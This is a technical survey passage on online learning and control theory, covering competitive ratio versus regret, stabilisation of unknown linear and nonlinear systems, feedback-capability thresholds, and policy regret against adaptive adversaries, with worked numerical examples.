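Daniely and Mansour showed how to achieve both in any metrical task system with finitely many states, if the adversary is oblivious and the agent knows T. Their agent simulates both methods and favours the competitive one. Its expected cost exceeds the competitive method's by at most a constant, so it keeps that method's ratio. The agent also has sublinear regret against the best fixed state on every sufficiently long interval.

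In paging with a cache of 100 pages, for example, the combined agent has a ratio of about 10.4. Its regret bound against the best fixed cache is useful only on intervals longer than about k² ln(nT), where k is the cache size, n is the number of pages, and T is the number of requests. With 1,000 pages and a million requests, that is roughly 200,000 requests, again ignoring constants. Daniely and Mansour found an efficient version for paging but not for the k-server problem.

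Zhang and colleagues combine methods for convex costs on a bounded region, using a weighted average of the two methods' settings. The weight on the low-regret method depends on how far it is ahead, with older rounds counting less. In a run of 10,000 rounds, this weight is only about 1.5% at half the lead that would bring it to 100%, so the agent loses little if the lead proves temporary. If no two settings are more than D apart, the agent's total cost is at most

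- the competitive method's cost + 2D, and
- the low-regret method's cost + 16D√(T ln T) + 6D.

With D = 1, the additions in the second bound total about 4,860 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.49 per round. Over a million rounds, they average 0.06 per round. In the example with slope 1/2, chasing every fault has a regret of 0.75 per round, so this guarantee would help little over 10,000 rounds.

These results conflict with another theorem in *A Tale of Two Metrics*, which extends the impossibility to agents that see the cost first in both measures. Its proof uses the costs x/2 and (1 − x)/2, as in the example with slope 1/2. For these costs, Zhang and colleagues achieve both a ratio of 4 and sublinear regret, so the extension cannot hold as stated. The proof covers only agents whose regret is nonnegative in every segment of the run, but an agent that sees costs first can beat every fixed setting in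 some segments and use those gains to offset losses in others. The theorem with mismatched timing is unaffected.

### Do curved costs help?

The impossibility proof uses linear costs, so it left open whether an agent can have both guarantees when costs are curved. Goel, Lin and colleagues (2019) show in *Beyond Online Balanced Descent* that it can if it sees each cost before acting and the movement cost is half the squared distance. They assume each cost the agent sees is m-strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as much as (m/2)x².

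The best possible ratio is then (1 + √(1 + 4/m))/2, which is 1.6 for m = 1 and 10.5 for m = 0.01. The ratio is worse for flat costs because the movement cost is the square of the step size. If the lowest-cost setting stays at 0 for a long time and then jumps to 1, the agent has to take one large step, while the designer can start early and take many small steps whose squares add up to less.

The agent chooses the setting that minimises the current cost plus a multiple of the movement cost. With a suitable multiple, it also has regret of order √(TL) against any designer whose total movement cost is at most L. But its guaranteed ratio can then be as high as 3/4 + 1/m, which is about 101 for m = 0.01. The paper left open whether an agent could have low regret and keep the best order of ratio. Zhang and colleagues' combination method now achieves this on bounded regions, adding only a constant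 to the competitive guarantee.

However, curvature alone does not remove the conflict. Suppose the costs alternate between 20x² and 20(1 − x)², and the two measures again use different timing. The best fixed setting, 1/2, has a cost of 5 per round. Any setting's costs in two neighbouring rounds add up to at least 10, so an agent with sublinear regret has a cost of at least about 5 per round when scored for the ratio. A designer who alternates between 0 and 1 has a movement cost of 1/2 per round, so the ratio is at least about 10, and steeper curves raise it further. Curvature does provide a ratio that does not depend on the number of dimensions, whereas for general convex costs in d dimensions, the ratio must be at least of order √d.

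### Both guarantees in linear control

In linear control, an agent can have both guarantees even though it acts before each disturbance arrives, because some disturbance-action policy closely approximates the controller with the best competitive ratio. In *Best of Both Worlds in Online Control*, Goel and colleagues show that if this policy uses disturbances from a number of past rounds that grows like log T, its total cost can exceed the competitive controller's by an arbitrarily small amount.

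The learning agent from the previous section therefore has low regret against this near-copy too, which gives

agent's cost ≤ near-copy's cost + R ≤ c × noncausal cost + ε + R.

Here c is the best possible ratio, ε is the small loss from copying, and R is the regret bound. R is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, but it can be as low as a power of log T for these quadratic costs.

In the boat example, where c is 3.618, the ratio guarantee limits the agent's average cost under random pushes to about 1.618, the same as the H2 controller's. Under a steady push of 1, the ratio guarantee allows an average cost of 3.618 per round. The regret guarantee is much stronger in that case, because the agent's average cost approaches that of the best disturbance-action policy, which is 1 per round.

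The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because both measures assign the same costs to the same actions. The adversary also cannot make the costs steeper. A larger disturbance raises the noncausal controller's cost as well as the agent's, so a finite ratio is possible without seeing the disturbance first. The regret comparator is now a policy that reacts to disturbances, and the class of such policies includes one with nearly the best ratio. In the earlier example, no fixed split of the work has a constant ratio for every slope.

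The result requires a finite best ratio, fixed quadratic costs and a limit on the size of each disturbance. It is also slightly weaker than an ordinary competitive guarantee, which allows only a constant added term. If the disturbances stop early, the noncausal cost stops growing but R keeps growing, so the bound no longer guarantees that the agent's cost stays within a fixed factor of the noncausal cost.

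### Choosing a standard

Someone choosing a standard for a self-correcting agent should first ask whether the agent sees a fault before it has to respond. A maintenance agent that reads an error report and then picks a fix usually does, so it is reasonable to ask for both guarantees if the run is long enough for the additions to be small. An agent that must have the right design in place before a fault arrives may be unable to guarantee any constant ratio if faults can be arbitrarily worse than design changes. Regret against a limited-change designer is a more realistic standard for that agent. In either case, both measures should use the same timing, since otherwise even an agent with full foresight could fail.

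The limit on the ratio should also be slightly above the best possible value. *Simultaneous Competitive and Regret Guarantees for TCP Acknowledgment* (Harada, Kawase and Sumita, 2026) studies a computer that confirms the arrival of data packets. Each confirmation costs 1 and covers every packet still waiting, but waiting also has a cost. An agent might similarly save up faults and repair them together. The best ratio that a deterministic method can guarantee is 2. If the computer's total cost must never exceed twice the optimum, whatever its random choices, then on some inputs its regret against the best of several given methods grows in proportion to the optimum.

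Allowing a factor of 2 + ε makes the regret sublinear. The algorithm tracks its margin below the limit, experiments with the given methods when the margin is large, and returns to a safer rule when it is small. For k methods, its expected regret is of order √(OPT × ln(k + 1)) + ln(1/ε), where OPT is the full-foresight cost. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 adds only about 4.6 to the last term, up to a constant factor, but sublinear regret is impossible when ε is zero.

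## What if the agent does not know the system it must keep under control?

The controllers two sections ago were given their system's response to every action. An agent that has to learn these responses while running faces a greater danger, because a wrong correction can enlarge the state, and a larger state makes the next error larger. We therefore have to ask whether the agent can keep the state bounded before we ask how far its average cost exceeds the designer's.

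### One unknown number

The simplest case has a single number as its state:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

The state x starts at 0, the disturbance w stays between −1 and 1, and the agent knows only that the fixed number a lies between −Δ and Δ. A designer who knows a sets u(t) = −a·x(t), which cancels everything except the latest disturbance, so |x| never exceeds 1. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) proves that the lowest bound on |x| a causal controller can guarantee without knowing a is exactly 1 + Δ.

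The proof that no controller can do better takes two rounds. In round 0 the agent has observed only a state of 0. The adversary picks w(0) = 1 or −1 to match the sign of u(0), so |x(1)| is at least 1. Because a has so far multiplied only 0, x(1) reveals nothing about it. The agent must now choose u(1) while every value of a is still possible. The adversary settles on a = Δ or a = −Δ, whichever makes a·x(1) point the same way as u(1), and adds a disturbance of size 1 in that direction. Then

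|x(2)| = Δ|x(1)| + |u(1)| + 1 ≥ 1 + Δ.

The adversary can wait until round 1 to choose the value of a because the agent would have seen the same things under any value. Ho shows that even if the agent acts randomly, an oblivious adversary can still force an expected peak of at least 1 + Δ.

The controller that achieves 1 + Δ tracks the interval of values that a could still have. The difference x(t+1) − u(t) equals a·x(t) + w(t), so each round with a nonzero state confines a to a window of width 2/|x(t)|. The controller discards everything outside the window and uses the midpoint of what remains as its estimate of a. If the remaining interval has width L(t), the estimate is wrong by at most L(t)/2, and the next state is at most L(t)|x(t)|/2 + 1. Ho proves that L(t+1)|x(t+1)| never exceeds L(t), because a large state also narrows the interval. The product therefore never exceeds the initial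 width of 2Δ, and no state exceeds Δ + 1.

With Δ = 5, the worst case starts with a disturbance that moves the state to 1. The midpoint is 0, so the controller does nothing. If a is 5 and the next disturbance is 1, the state jumps to 6. This jump means a must be between 5 and 7, and 5 is the only value in that range that was possible before. The controller now knows a exactly and keeps |x| at 1 or less from then on. If the adversary instead chooses a disturbance of −1, the state moves to 4 and a could be anything from 3 to 5, but the next state can reach at most 5.

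The smallest peak the agent can guarantee depends on how uncertain it is about a, not on how unstable the system is. If the agent knows only that a lies in an interval of width D, that peak is 1 + D/2, so an agent that knows a is between 99 and 101 can guarantee a peak of 2.

Ho also bounds the peak for several standard ways of learning. An agent that experiments while the state is 0, with a push of size η, raises its worst peak by at least ηΔ, because the unknown a multiplies the push before the agent can learn from it. An agent that experiments and then stops updating its estimate does worse. If its experimental pushes never exceed 1, the adversary can cancel each one and keep the state at 0, so the agent learns nothing and its peak has no limit when Δ is at least 1.

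| Value of a that the agent acts on | Worst peak for Δ = 5 |
|---|---|
| The true value | 1 |
| Midpoint of the remaining interval | 6 |
| Remaining value closest to 0 | at least 9 |
| Estimate fixed for good after experimenting | at least 11 |
| An endpoint of the remaining interval | at least 19 |

These comparisons apply when only the peak matters and actions are not penalized. Ho notes that when squared penalties add up over the run, the best controller may experiment deliberately.

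### Low regret without a bounded state

A regret bound does not guarantee that the state stays within a fixed limit. Ho shows this by adding a pointless push to the midpoint controller at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each push larger than the last. If a failure is any round in which |x| exceeds 1 by more than a small margin, then after the first few rounds each push causes at most three failures, because the controller can work out a almost exactly from the large state and then bring the state back. The agent's regret against a designer who knows a grows only like log T, but the peak of |x| grows without limit. Using |x| as the loss does not help, since pushes that grow like √t then give regret of order √T and still have no upper limit.

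The midpoint controller, which has the best possible peak, can have regret that grows linearly. Suppose Δ is 5, a is 1, and the only disturbance is a push of 1/6 in round 0. The midpoint is 0, so the controller does nothing, and because a is 1, the state stays at 1/6. Each later observation confines a to the window from −5 to 7, which rules out nothing, so the controller never learns a. A designer who knew a would return the state to 0 in one round. With |x| as the loss, the regret after 10,000 rounds is about 1,667.

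The first example is the stronger argument against regret as a safety standard. A regret bound limits the state somewhat, because with |x| as the loss, no single state can exceed the designer's total loss plus the regret. That rules out exponential growth, but the limit rises with the length of the run. The second example concerns only one controller. Others have the same worst peak, and Ho does not prove that all of them have linear regret.

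### A wholly unknown function

Now suppose the agent does not even know the form of the system, which is

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t)

for some unknown function f and bounded disturbances. A designer who knows f sets u = −f(x) and again leaves only the disturbance, however steep f is. For an agent that has to learn f, the steepness decides everything. The growth slope of f is, in effect, the smallest L for which

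|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| + c

holds for all x and y with some constant c. The constant allows for jumps and wiggles, so 2x + 100 sin x has slope 2, while x² has no finite slope.

Xie and Guo proved in 2000 that if L is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, one feedback law can keep the state bounded for every f with slope at most L. At or above that value, every feedback law fails for some such f. Lei Guo's survey, *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, describes a controller that works below the threshold. The controller finds the earlier state nearest to the present one, calculates what f contributed there, and uses that as its estimate of f now. It then chooses an action that cancels the estimate and moves the state toward the middle of the range visited so far. If the nearest earlier state is very close, the estimate is good enough for the controller to track the designer's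 target instead.

A short calculation shows where 2.91 comes from. Suppose the visited range has length R and the latest state extended it by e. The nearest earlier state is e away, so, ignoring constants, the estimate of f is wrong by at most L·e. The controller aims for the middle of the range, so the next state lands outside it by at most L·e − R/2. With R = 2, e = 1 and a slope of L = 2, the range can grow by a further 1 and then 0.5, after which the next state must land inside it. With L = 3, the extensions can be 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the range doubles every round.

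In general, the range in the worst case follows

R(t+1) = (L + ½)R(t) − L·R(t−1).

For slopes above 1, it can grow forever only if z² − (L + ½)z + L = 0 has a real solution. That requires (L + ½)² ≥ 4L, which gives L ≥ 3/2 + √2.

Staying below the threshold does not guarantee good performance. With a slope of 2.9 and the same starting values, the range can grow from 2 to about 16 billion before it stops growing.

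Many real systems run continuously, and the agent chooses how often to measure and correct them. Guo reports a related result for systems whose rate of change is at most L|x| + c. An agent that acts every h seconds can keep all of these systems bounded if Lh is below ln 4 (about 1.39), but no feedback law can do so if Lh is above 7.53. The question was still open for values in between when Guo wrote. Because these limits apply to the product Lh, a system that drifts twice as fast needs corrections about twice as often.

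An agent can handle much steeper functions if it knows their shape. If f(x) grows like θx^b, and the agent knows b but not the coefficient θ, feedback can stabilise the system exactly when b is below 4. This limit exists because the disturbances leave a small error in even the best estimate of θ, and f magnifies that error from one round to the next. Guo notes that without disturbances, control is trivial for any growth rate.

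Liu (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent*, finds that if the exponent b is unknown too, the limit falls from 4 to 3√3/2, about 2.6. At any one state size, a larger coefficient can look the same as a larger exponent, but the two have very different effects as the state grows. The limit stays at 4 if the agent has a finite list of possible exponents. An agent can therefore stabilise the system if it knows b is either 3 or 3.1, but not if b could be anything between them.

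### Large systems

The Xie–Guo theorem covers a state with one number. In August 2026, Liu, in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, extended it to states with d numbers, each of which may depend on all the others. There is again an exact threshold, Γ_d, and for large d it is approximately

Γ_d ≈ 1 + (ln d)/(2d).

The remaining error is of order (ln ln d)/d, so for moderate d Liu's explicit bounds are more informative.

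| Numbers in the state (d) | Threshold for the growth slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.914 |
| 2 | between 1.4 and 2.914 |
| 100 | between 1 and 1.141 |
| 1,000 | between 1 and 1.01975 |

A system with a slope below 1 needs no feedback, because its state stays bounded if the agent does nothing. With 1,000 numbers in the state, every feedback law fails for some system at a slope of 1.02, even without disturbances. A designer who knew the function could control all of these systems. Feedback from an agent that knows only the slope therefore adds almost nothing in a large system.

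This is because a high-dimensional space has many directions in which a state can be new. On a line, a state can be far from all earlier states only by landing beyond one end of the visited range. In many dimensions, it can be far from every earlier state without being much farther from the starting point, so the agent's experience takes much longer to become useful. If the slope is even slightly above 1, the distance from the start can grow a little each round while the state keeps moving in new directions. In any fixed dimension, the state eventually runs out of new directions, so the threshold always stays above 1.

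Liu proves the result by treating control as a game. The adversary wins if the state escapes and the adversary's responses all fit some function of the permitted slope. A theorem in set theory guarantees that one of the two players has a winning strategy, and Γ_d is the slope at which the winner changes. For slopes up to a smaller limit, such as 1.4 in two dimensions, the agent can win with a simple rule, which is to cancel the response it saw at the nearest earlier state and aim for the starting point.

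The result assumes that any part of the state can affect any other in unknown ways. Many large systems have more structure, which can make a great difference. *Feedback Capacity over Networks* (Li and Shi, 2017) studies a network in which every node has the same unknown one-dimensional function, but the agent knows how strongly the nodes affect one another. The threshold is 2.91 divided by the largest total weight of the connections into any node. With a total weight of 1 per node, the threshold is 2.91 whether there are ten nodes or a thousand, because what the agent learns at one node applies to all of them. With a total weight of 3, the threshold falls to 0.97.

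### Learning a linear system

Linear systems are easier because the agent only has to learn the entries of two matrices, A for how the state changes by itself and B for the effect of the action. But Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, prove that an agent with no prior controller can have regret that grows exponentially with the dimension d. The proof needs no disturbances. B is the identity matrix, so each action is added directly to the state, and the entries of A are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 40/d. A designer who knows A cancels the first state at once with u = −Ax, so the total cost is a constant.

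The agent learns about A only by seeing what A does to particular vectors. To make the result stronger, Chen and Hazan let the agent see the effect of A on both its state and its action every round. After d/8 rounds, the agent has seen A's effect on at most d/4 independent directions, so A remains random in the others. The part of the state in a new direction therefore produces a random result, which the agent could not have cancelled in advance. With high probability, the squared length of this uncontrolled part at least doubles every round. For a system with 800 variables, the squared length of the state after 100 rounds is at least 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹.

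Ho expects a similar pattern for the peak. For an unknown n × n matrix with entries between −Δ and Δ, Ho conjectures that the adversary can force roughly one jump per direction, so the lowest possible peak grows like Δⁿ.

Chen and Hazan also give an efficient algorithm that nearly matches their lower bound. It estimates A and B by applying an enormous input along one coordinate at a time, so that the system's response is much larger than the disturbances. It then computes a stabilising rule, waits for the state to settle, and learns the best controller as if the system had been known to be stable from the start. For strongly convex costs, its regret is an exponential startup term plus a term of order √T. The startup term is added only once, so the average regret still vanishes. But in the example with 800 variables, the run would have to last about 10³⁰ rounds before the average regret fell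 to 1. Chen and Hazan leave open whether an algorithm can achieve such a bound without exponentially large inputs.

This exponential term disappears if the agent starts with a rule that keeps the system stable, even one that performs poorly. *Rate-Optimal Online Convex Optimization in Adaptive Linear Control*, by Cassel, Cohen and Koren, gives an algorithm that starts from such a rule and has regret of order √T, with other factors that grow only polynomially with the dimension. The disturbances are random, but an adversary can change the convex cost functions every round. For a large linear system, the most valuable thing a designer can provide may therefore be one crude stabilising rule, because the agent can learn the rest with moderate regret. That is still a demanding requirement, and *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) lists the need for a single law that stabilises the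 entire state among the restrictive assumptions behind existing regret guarantees.

### Systems that keep changing

Everything so far assumes that the unknown system stays the same. In the scalar example, Ho shows that if a can change every round and Δ is at least 1, no controller can keep the state bounded. Each round, the adversary sees the action and then chooses the sign of a so that a·x has the same sign as the action. With Δ = 2, the state can reach 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, because the controller can't use past observations to predict the next value of a.

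Slower or more predictable change is less harmful. Guo considers a system in which a switches between two values, with probability p each round, and the agent cannot see which one applies. Feedback can stabilise it exactly when

(difference between the values)² × p(1 − p) < 1.

If p is 1/2, the two values must differ by less than 2. If p is 0.01, they can differ by up to about 10, because the agent usually has time to find out which value applies. The limit is also about 10 when p is 0.99, because a system that switches almost every round is also easy to predict.

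Change can cause linear regret even when there is no risk of the state growing. *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems*, by Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues, studies systems in which both A and B vary. It measures variability by σ², the average squared difference between the system's response in each round and its average response over the run. It proves that every agent's regret can be at least of order σT against the best fixed policy that responds to past disturbances. In the paper's example, A is always zero, so nothing carries over from one state to the next, but B is drawn at random each round. That policy responds to the actual disturbances, while the agent sees only the new state and cannot tell how much of it came from the disturbance and how much from its own action.

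Sublinear regret is possible if the system is unknown but fixed, or if it varies in a way the agent knows. For a system that is both unknown and varying, Minasyan and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is of order T^(2/3) plus a term that depends on how much the system varies, provided the system is stable or the agent starts with a stabilising rule. The average regret therefore still vanishes if the system changes little enough over the run.

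The choice of comparator also matters more when the system changes, because disturbance-action policies may then no longer closely match linear feedback. Minasyan and colleagues construct varying systems in which a policy of one kind has no cost, while every policy of the other kind has a cost proportional to T. Finding the best fixed rule that responds only to the current state is also NP-hard, even with full knowledge of every change, so the designer's rule in that comparison may be infeasible to compute.

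### When the model is only approximately right

Real systems are rarely exactly linear, so an agent that learns a linear model has to tolerate some error in it. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (Chen, Ghai and colleagues, 2022) limits the total size of the model's errors to at most h times the total size of the states so far, where total size is the square root of the sum of squares. With h = 0.01, the errors can be up to 1% as large as the states by this measure. Unlike an outside disturbance, this error grows with the state, so a controller that lets the state grow while it learns also makes its model less accurate.

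The standard test for stability under such errors is the small-gain theorem. A controller's gain is the largest ratio of the size of the states to the size of the outside disturbances, and the theorem guarantees stability if h is below roughly one over the gain. Learning an unknown linear system can require a gain exponential in the dimension, in which case the theorem guarantees stability only when h is exponentially small.

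That test is too pessimistic. Cusumano and Poolla had already shown in 1988 that a controller can tolerate an error that does not shrink with the dimension, but their algorithm can take exponential time and its gain can be doubly exponential. Chen and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for systems with as many independent controls as state variables. It tolerates any h up to 1/(12√d), however large the entries of A are. With 100 variables, that is an error of about 0.8%. The algorithm's gain is still exponential in d, close to the lower bound, and under some further conditions it also bounds the competitive ratio. The agent can therefore keep the system stable with a slightly wrong model, but its guaranteed cost may still be exponentially higher than that of a designer who knew the system and its disturbances.

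## What if the agent's corrections change what goes wrong next?

Most of the regret bounds so far assume that the agent's actions don't affect the disturbances. But a quick patch can cause a second fault, and an attacker who meets one defence will try to get around it.

Suppose an agent meets the same fault in every round and can either repair it or patch it. A repair has a loss of 0.1. A patch has no loss in its own round, but it causes a side effect with a loss of 0.5 in the next round, whatever the agent does then. Over 1,000 rounds, the total loss is 100 if the agent always repairs and 499.5 if it always patches.

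Ordinary regret nevertheless makes patching look like the right choice. It holds the side effects of the agent's own patches fixed and calculates what a repair would have changed in each round. Each repair would have added 0.1 to a side effect already there, bringing the total loss to 599.5. Patching therefore counts as the best fixed design, and the agent that always patches has no regret. An agent using exponential weights would learn to patch, because patching gives 0.1 less loss in every round.

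Policy regret compares the agent with a designer who had used the other design from the start and met only that design's side effects.

| Agent | Its loss | Loss of the other design, with the agent's side effects | Ordinary regret | Loss of the other design, with its own side effects | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always patches | 499.5 | 599.5 | 0 | 100 | 399.5 |
| Always repairs | 100 | 0 | 100 | 499.5 | 0 |

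To define the two measures exactly, let f_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the loss in round t after the agent has taken actions x₁ to x_t. Then

ordinary regret = Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y),

policy regret = Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

Ordinary regret and policy regret are equal if the loss depends only on the latest action. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, the 2012 paper by Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari that named policy regret, points out that the ordinary comparator describes an impossible situation in which the designer plays y in secret while the environment keeps reacting to the agent's actions. An agent can also lower its ordinary regret by causing conditions in which every alternative looks bad.

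### An environment that never forgets

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that if losses can depend on all of the agent's past actions, every agent has linear policy regret in some environment. The proof uses only the agent's first action. Let y be the action the agent is most likely to take in round 1. The environment sets the loss to 0 in round 1. From round 2 on, every action has a loss of 1 if the first action was y, and 0 otherwise.

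The agent's expected loss is p(T − 1). A designer who always plays some other action loses nothing, so the agent's policy regret is at least p(T − 1). With 16 designs, p is at least 1/16, so the expected policy regret over 10,000 rounds is at least about 625. Ordinary regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

This adversary sets a trap in the first round, but a subtler one can defeat a particular algorithm without a trap. EXP3, the bandit algorithm described earlier, chooses each design with a probability that an adversary can calculate from past rounds. If the adversary sets each design's loss equal to that probability, EXP3 eventually spreads its choices evenly and loses about 1/16 per round with 16 designs. If a designer kept to one design instead, the adversary's simulated EXP3 would choose that design with a falling probability, so the designer's total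 loss would grow sublinearly.

### Holding each choice for a block of rounds

The agent can achieve sublinear policy regret if the loss in each round depends only on the designs used in that round and the m rounds before it. The agent divides the run into blocks of τ rounds, with τ greater than m, and keeps one design throughout each block. After the first m rounds of a block, the losses depend only on that design, so they are the same as if the agent had used it from the start of the run.

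An ordinary bandit algorithm chooses the design for each block. It treats the block as a single round and receives the block's average loss. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the agent's policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's regret over T/τ blocks, multiplied by τ because each block stands for τ rounds. The second allows for m misleading rounds in each block, and the third for an unfinished block at the end. Long blocks increase the first term because the algorithm makes fewer choices to learn from, and short blocks increase the second. For EXP3 with N designs, the best block length grows like T^(1/3), and the bound is about

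(m + 1)(7N ln N)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

With 16 designs, m = 1 and a million rounds, the blocks are about 15 rounds long and the bound is about 135,000, or 0.14 per round. If the environment does not react, EXP3's bound for the same run is about 9,400. In the patching example, the average loss is at least about 0.47 in a block of 15 patches and at most 0.13 in a block of repairs, so the agent can learn to repair.

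The same method works against a designer limited to S changes, provided the bandit algorithm has a regret bound against such designers. The changes fall in at most S blocks, so they add at most Sτ to the regret.

### The loss from switching

The simplest environment that reacts has a switching cost: the agent takes an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes its design. If the agent sees every design's loss, it can keep both its regret and its number of switches to order √T. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that an agent that sees only its own loss cannot do better than order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

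*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) had already given a simple argument for this rate. In it, design A's loss follows a random walk with steps of about 1, and B's loss follows the same walk at a fixed distance of T^(−1/3) above or below it. An agent that stays with one design sees only the walk, so it can't learn which design is better. Each switch gives the agent one comparison, but the walk also moves by about 1 in that round, so the agent needs about T^(2/3) comparisons to detect the difference.

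With a million rounds, the difference is 0.01 and the agent needs about 10,000 switches, each of which adds a loss of 1. If it switches much less often, it cannot identify the better design, and its regret is again on the order of 10,000.

A random walk this long takes the losses far outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues avoided this with a walk in which each round's value builds on that of an earlier round, not always the one just before. To find the earlier round, we write the round's number in binary and change its last 1 to 0, so round 180 builds on round 176. With a million rounds, no value is the sum of more than 20 steps, and a single switch still reveals little. The explicit lower bound on regret is only about 13 for 16 designs and a million rounds, so the result matters for how fast regret grows rather than how large it is in practice.

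Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found the exact rate up to a constant factor:

N^(1/3) T^(2/3) / (ln(2 + T/N))^(2/3).

For 16 designs and a million rounds, the divisor is about 5, so keeping one design throughout each block is not quite optimal. Gan's agent also switches at random moments within a block. It gives the most weight to the losses just before and after a switch, because the shared random walk has had the least time to move between them.

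The adversary relies on this shared movement. If the losses are instead independent draws from a fixed distribution, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that an agent can keep its regret to almost order √T while switching actions only about log log T times.

More general reactions are harder to handle than switching costs, even with full feedback, where the agent sees the loss each action would have produced in the current round. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) proves this by delaying each action's loss by one round. The agent sees what loss it would receive if it acted differently now, but that loss depends on its previous action. It never learns what loss a different previous action would have produced, so full feedback gives it no more information than bandit feedback.

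The following table gives the growth of the best achievable policy regret for a fixed number of designs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| How the environment reacts | Agent sees every action's loss | Agent sees only its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | √T | √T |
| Switching costs only | √T | T^(2/3) |
| To the last m actions | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| To the whole past | T | T |

### When low regret of one kind rules out the other

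In the patching example, an agent cannot have both low ordinary regret and low policy regret. If it repairs in n of the 1,000 rounds, its ordinary regret is 0.1n and its policy regret is about 0.4(1,000 − n). *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) states a theorem that in some environments with short memories, every sequence of actions with sublinear regret of one kind has linear regret of the other.

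The game in their proof sketch does not prove the theorem, however. If a player's last two actions match, repeating that action earns 1/2 and switching earns 1. If they differ, any action earns 0. Always repeating one action earns 1/2 per round but has linear ordinary regret, because switching would have earned 1. But a player who keeps repeating the sequence A A B B also averages 1/2 and always takes the best action available at the time, so it has neither kind of regret. The patching example still proves the theorem.

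Arora and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears when two self-interested players both use stable learning algorithms with low ordinary regret. An algorithm is stable if the other player's last few moves have little effect on its choices. When both players' algorithms are stable, ordinary and policy regret are therefore nearly the same. Exponential weights and EXP3 are both stable.

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, object that this assumption excludes opponents who respond to recent moves, the ones that make policy regret necessary. Their example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who use it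 earn 0.6 each per round, whereas two who always defect earn 0.2 each. Yet tit-for-tat has linear ordinary regret, because defecting would have earned more if the other player had not responded. If both players keep their ordinary regret low, they end up defecting.

### Opponents with a fixed way of responding

The T^(2/3) lower bounds depend on losses that can change arbitrarily from round to round. If the environment always reacts the same way, old evidence stays valid and the agent can sometimes do better. Researchers have studied this in Markov games, where the agent and an opponent move through a set of states together. Here, each round is an episode of H steps, and a design is a policy that gives the agent's action for every state and step.

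Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, prove that learning can be impractical even when the opponent follows a fixed reaction rule. If the opponent can respond in unrelated ways to two nearly identical policies, the agent learns nothing about one by trying the other. Its regret can then grow linearly until it has tried a large share of the policies. With A actions, S states and H steps, there are A^(HS) deterministic policies, which is more than a million for two actions, five states and four steps.

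Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is consistent. If two policies prescribe the same action in a given state and step, the opponent responds to both the same way there. When the opponent reacts only to the current policy, the agent has to learn just HSA responses (40 in this example), and its policy regret is of order √T. They also prove a √T bound for longer memories, but it gets worse if some states are hard to reach. Both algorithms have to search all the policies, which is feasible only in small games.

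Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested opponent would be consistent, unlike a malicious one. This seems doubtful, because an opponent's best move in one state can depend on what the agent will do in later states.

In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026), the agent sees only partial signals of the state, but these must reveal enough about the hidden state for the agent to learn from them. The opponent remembers the last m policies, and its response at each point may change only gradually as the action it would expect from the agent there changes.

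Arora's agent keeps one policy for a block of episodes and discards the data from the first m − 1 episodes, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous policy. The maximum block length doubles each time, so a run of a million episodes has only about 20 planned changes. The agent also ends a block early if the results contradict the model it used to choose the policy. Without this test, one badly informed choice could last for a constant fraction of the T episodes. The agent's policy regret with the test is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on the √T growth.

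### Which comparison fits a designer with foresight?

Policy regret is the right measure of what a designer with foresight would have achieved, because the environment would have reacted to the designer's own choice. Since there is no longer a single sequence of disturbances, the designer must know how the environment would respond to each design. In the competitive ratio for paging and the k-server problem, the designer's performance already depends on its own earlier moves, not the agent's.

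Policy regret is harder to measure than ordinary regret, which an evaluator can calculate from a log that records the loss every action would have caused in each round. A log of 1,000 patches does not show how 1,000 repairs would have turned out, and logs of language-model agents have the same problem. To measure policy regret, the evaluator has to run the other design from the start or have a reliable model of how the environment reacts.

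The choice of comparator also matters. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) describes two actions, each with a loss of 1 if the agent also used it in the previous round and 0 otherwise. Repeating either action for T rounds gives a total loss of T − 1, while alternating between them gives a loss of 0. An agent that never changes its action therefore has no policy regret against a fixed action, but a regret of T − 1 against the best sequence.

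An agent can take exponentially long to do nearly as well as the best sequence of actions, even if the rule for how the environment reacts never changes. Malik and colleagues consider an environment in which every action has a loss of 1 unless the agent has just completed a secret sequence of m actions. With two actions to choose from and m = 30, finding the sequence takes on the order of a billion rounds. But if each action's loss depends only on how often the agent used it in the last m rounds, their algorithm has regret of order mN√T for N actions and T rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

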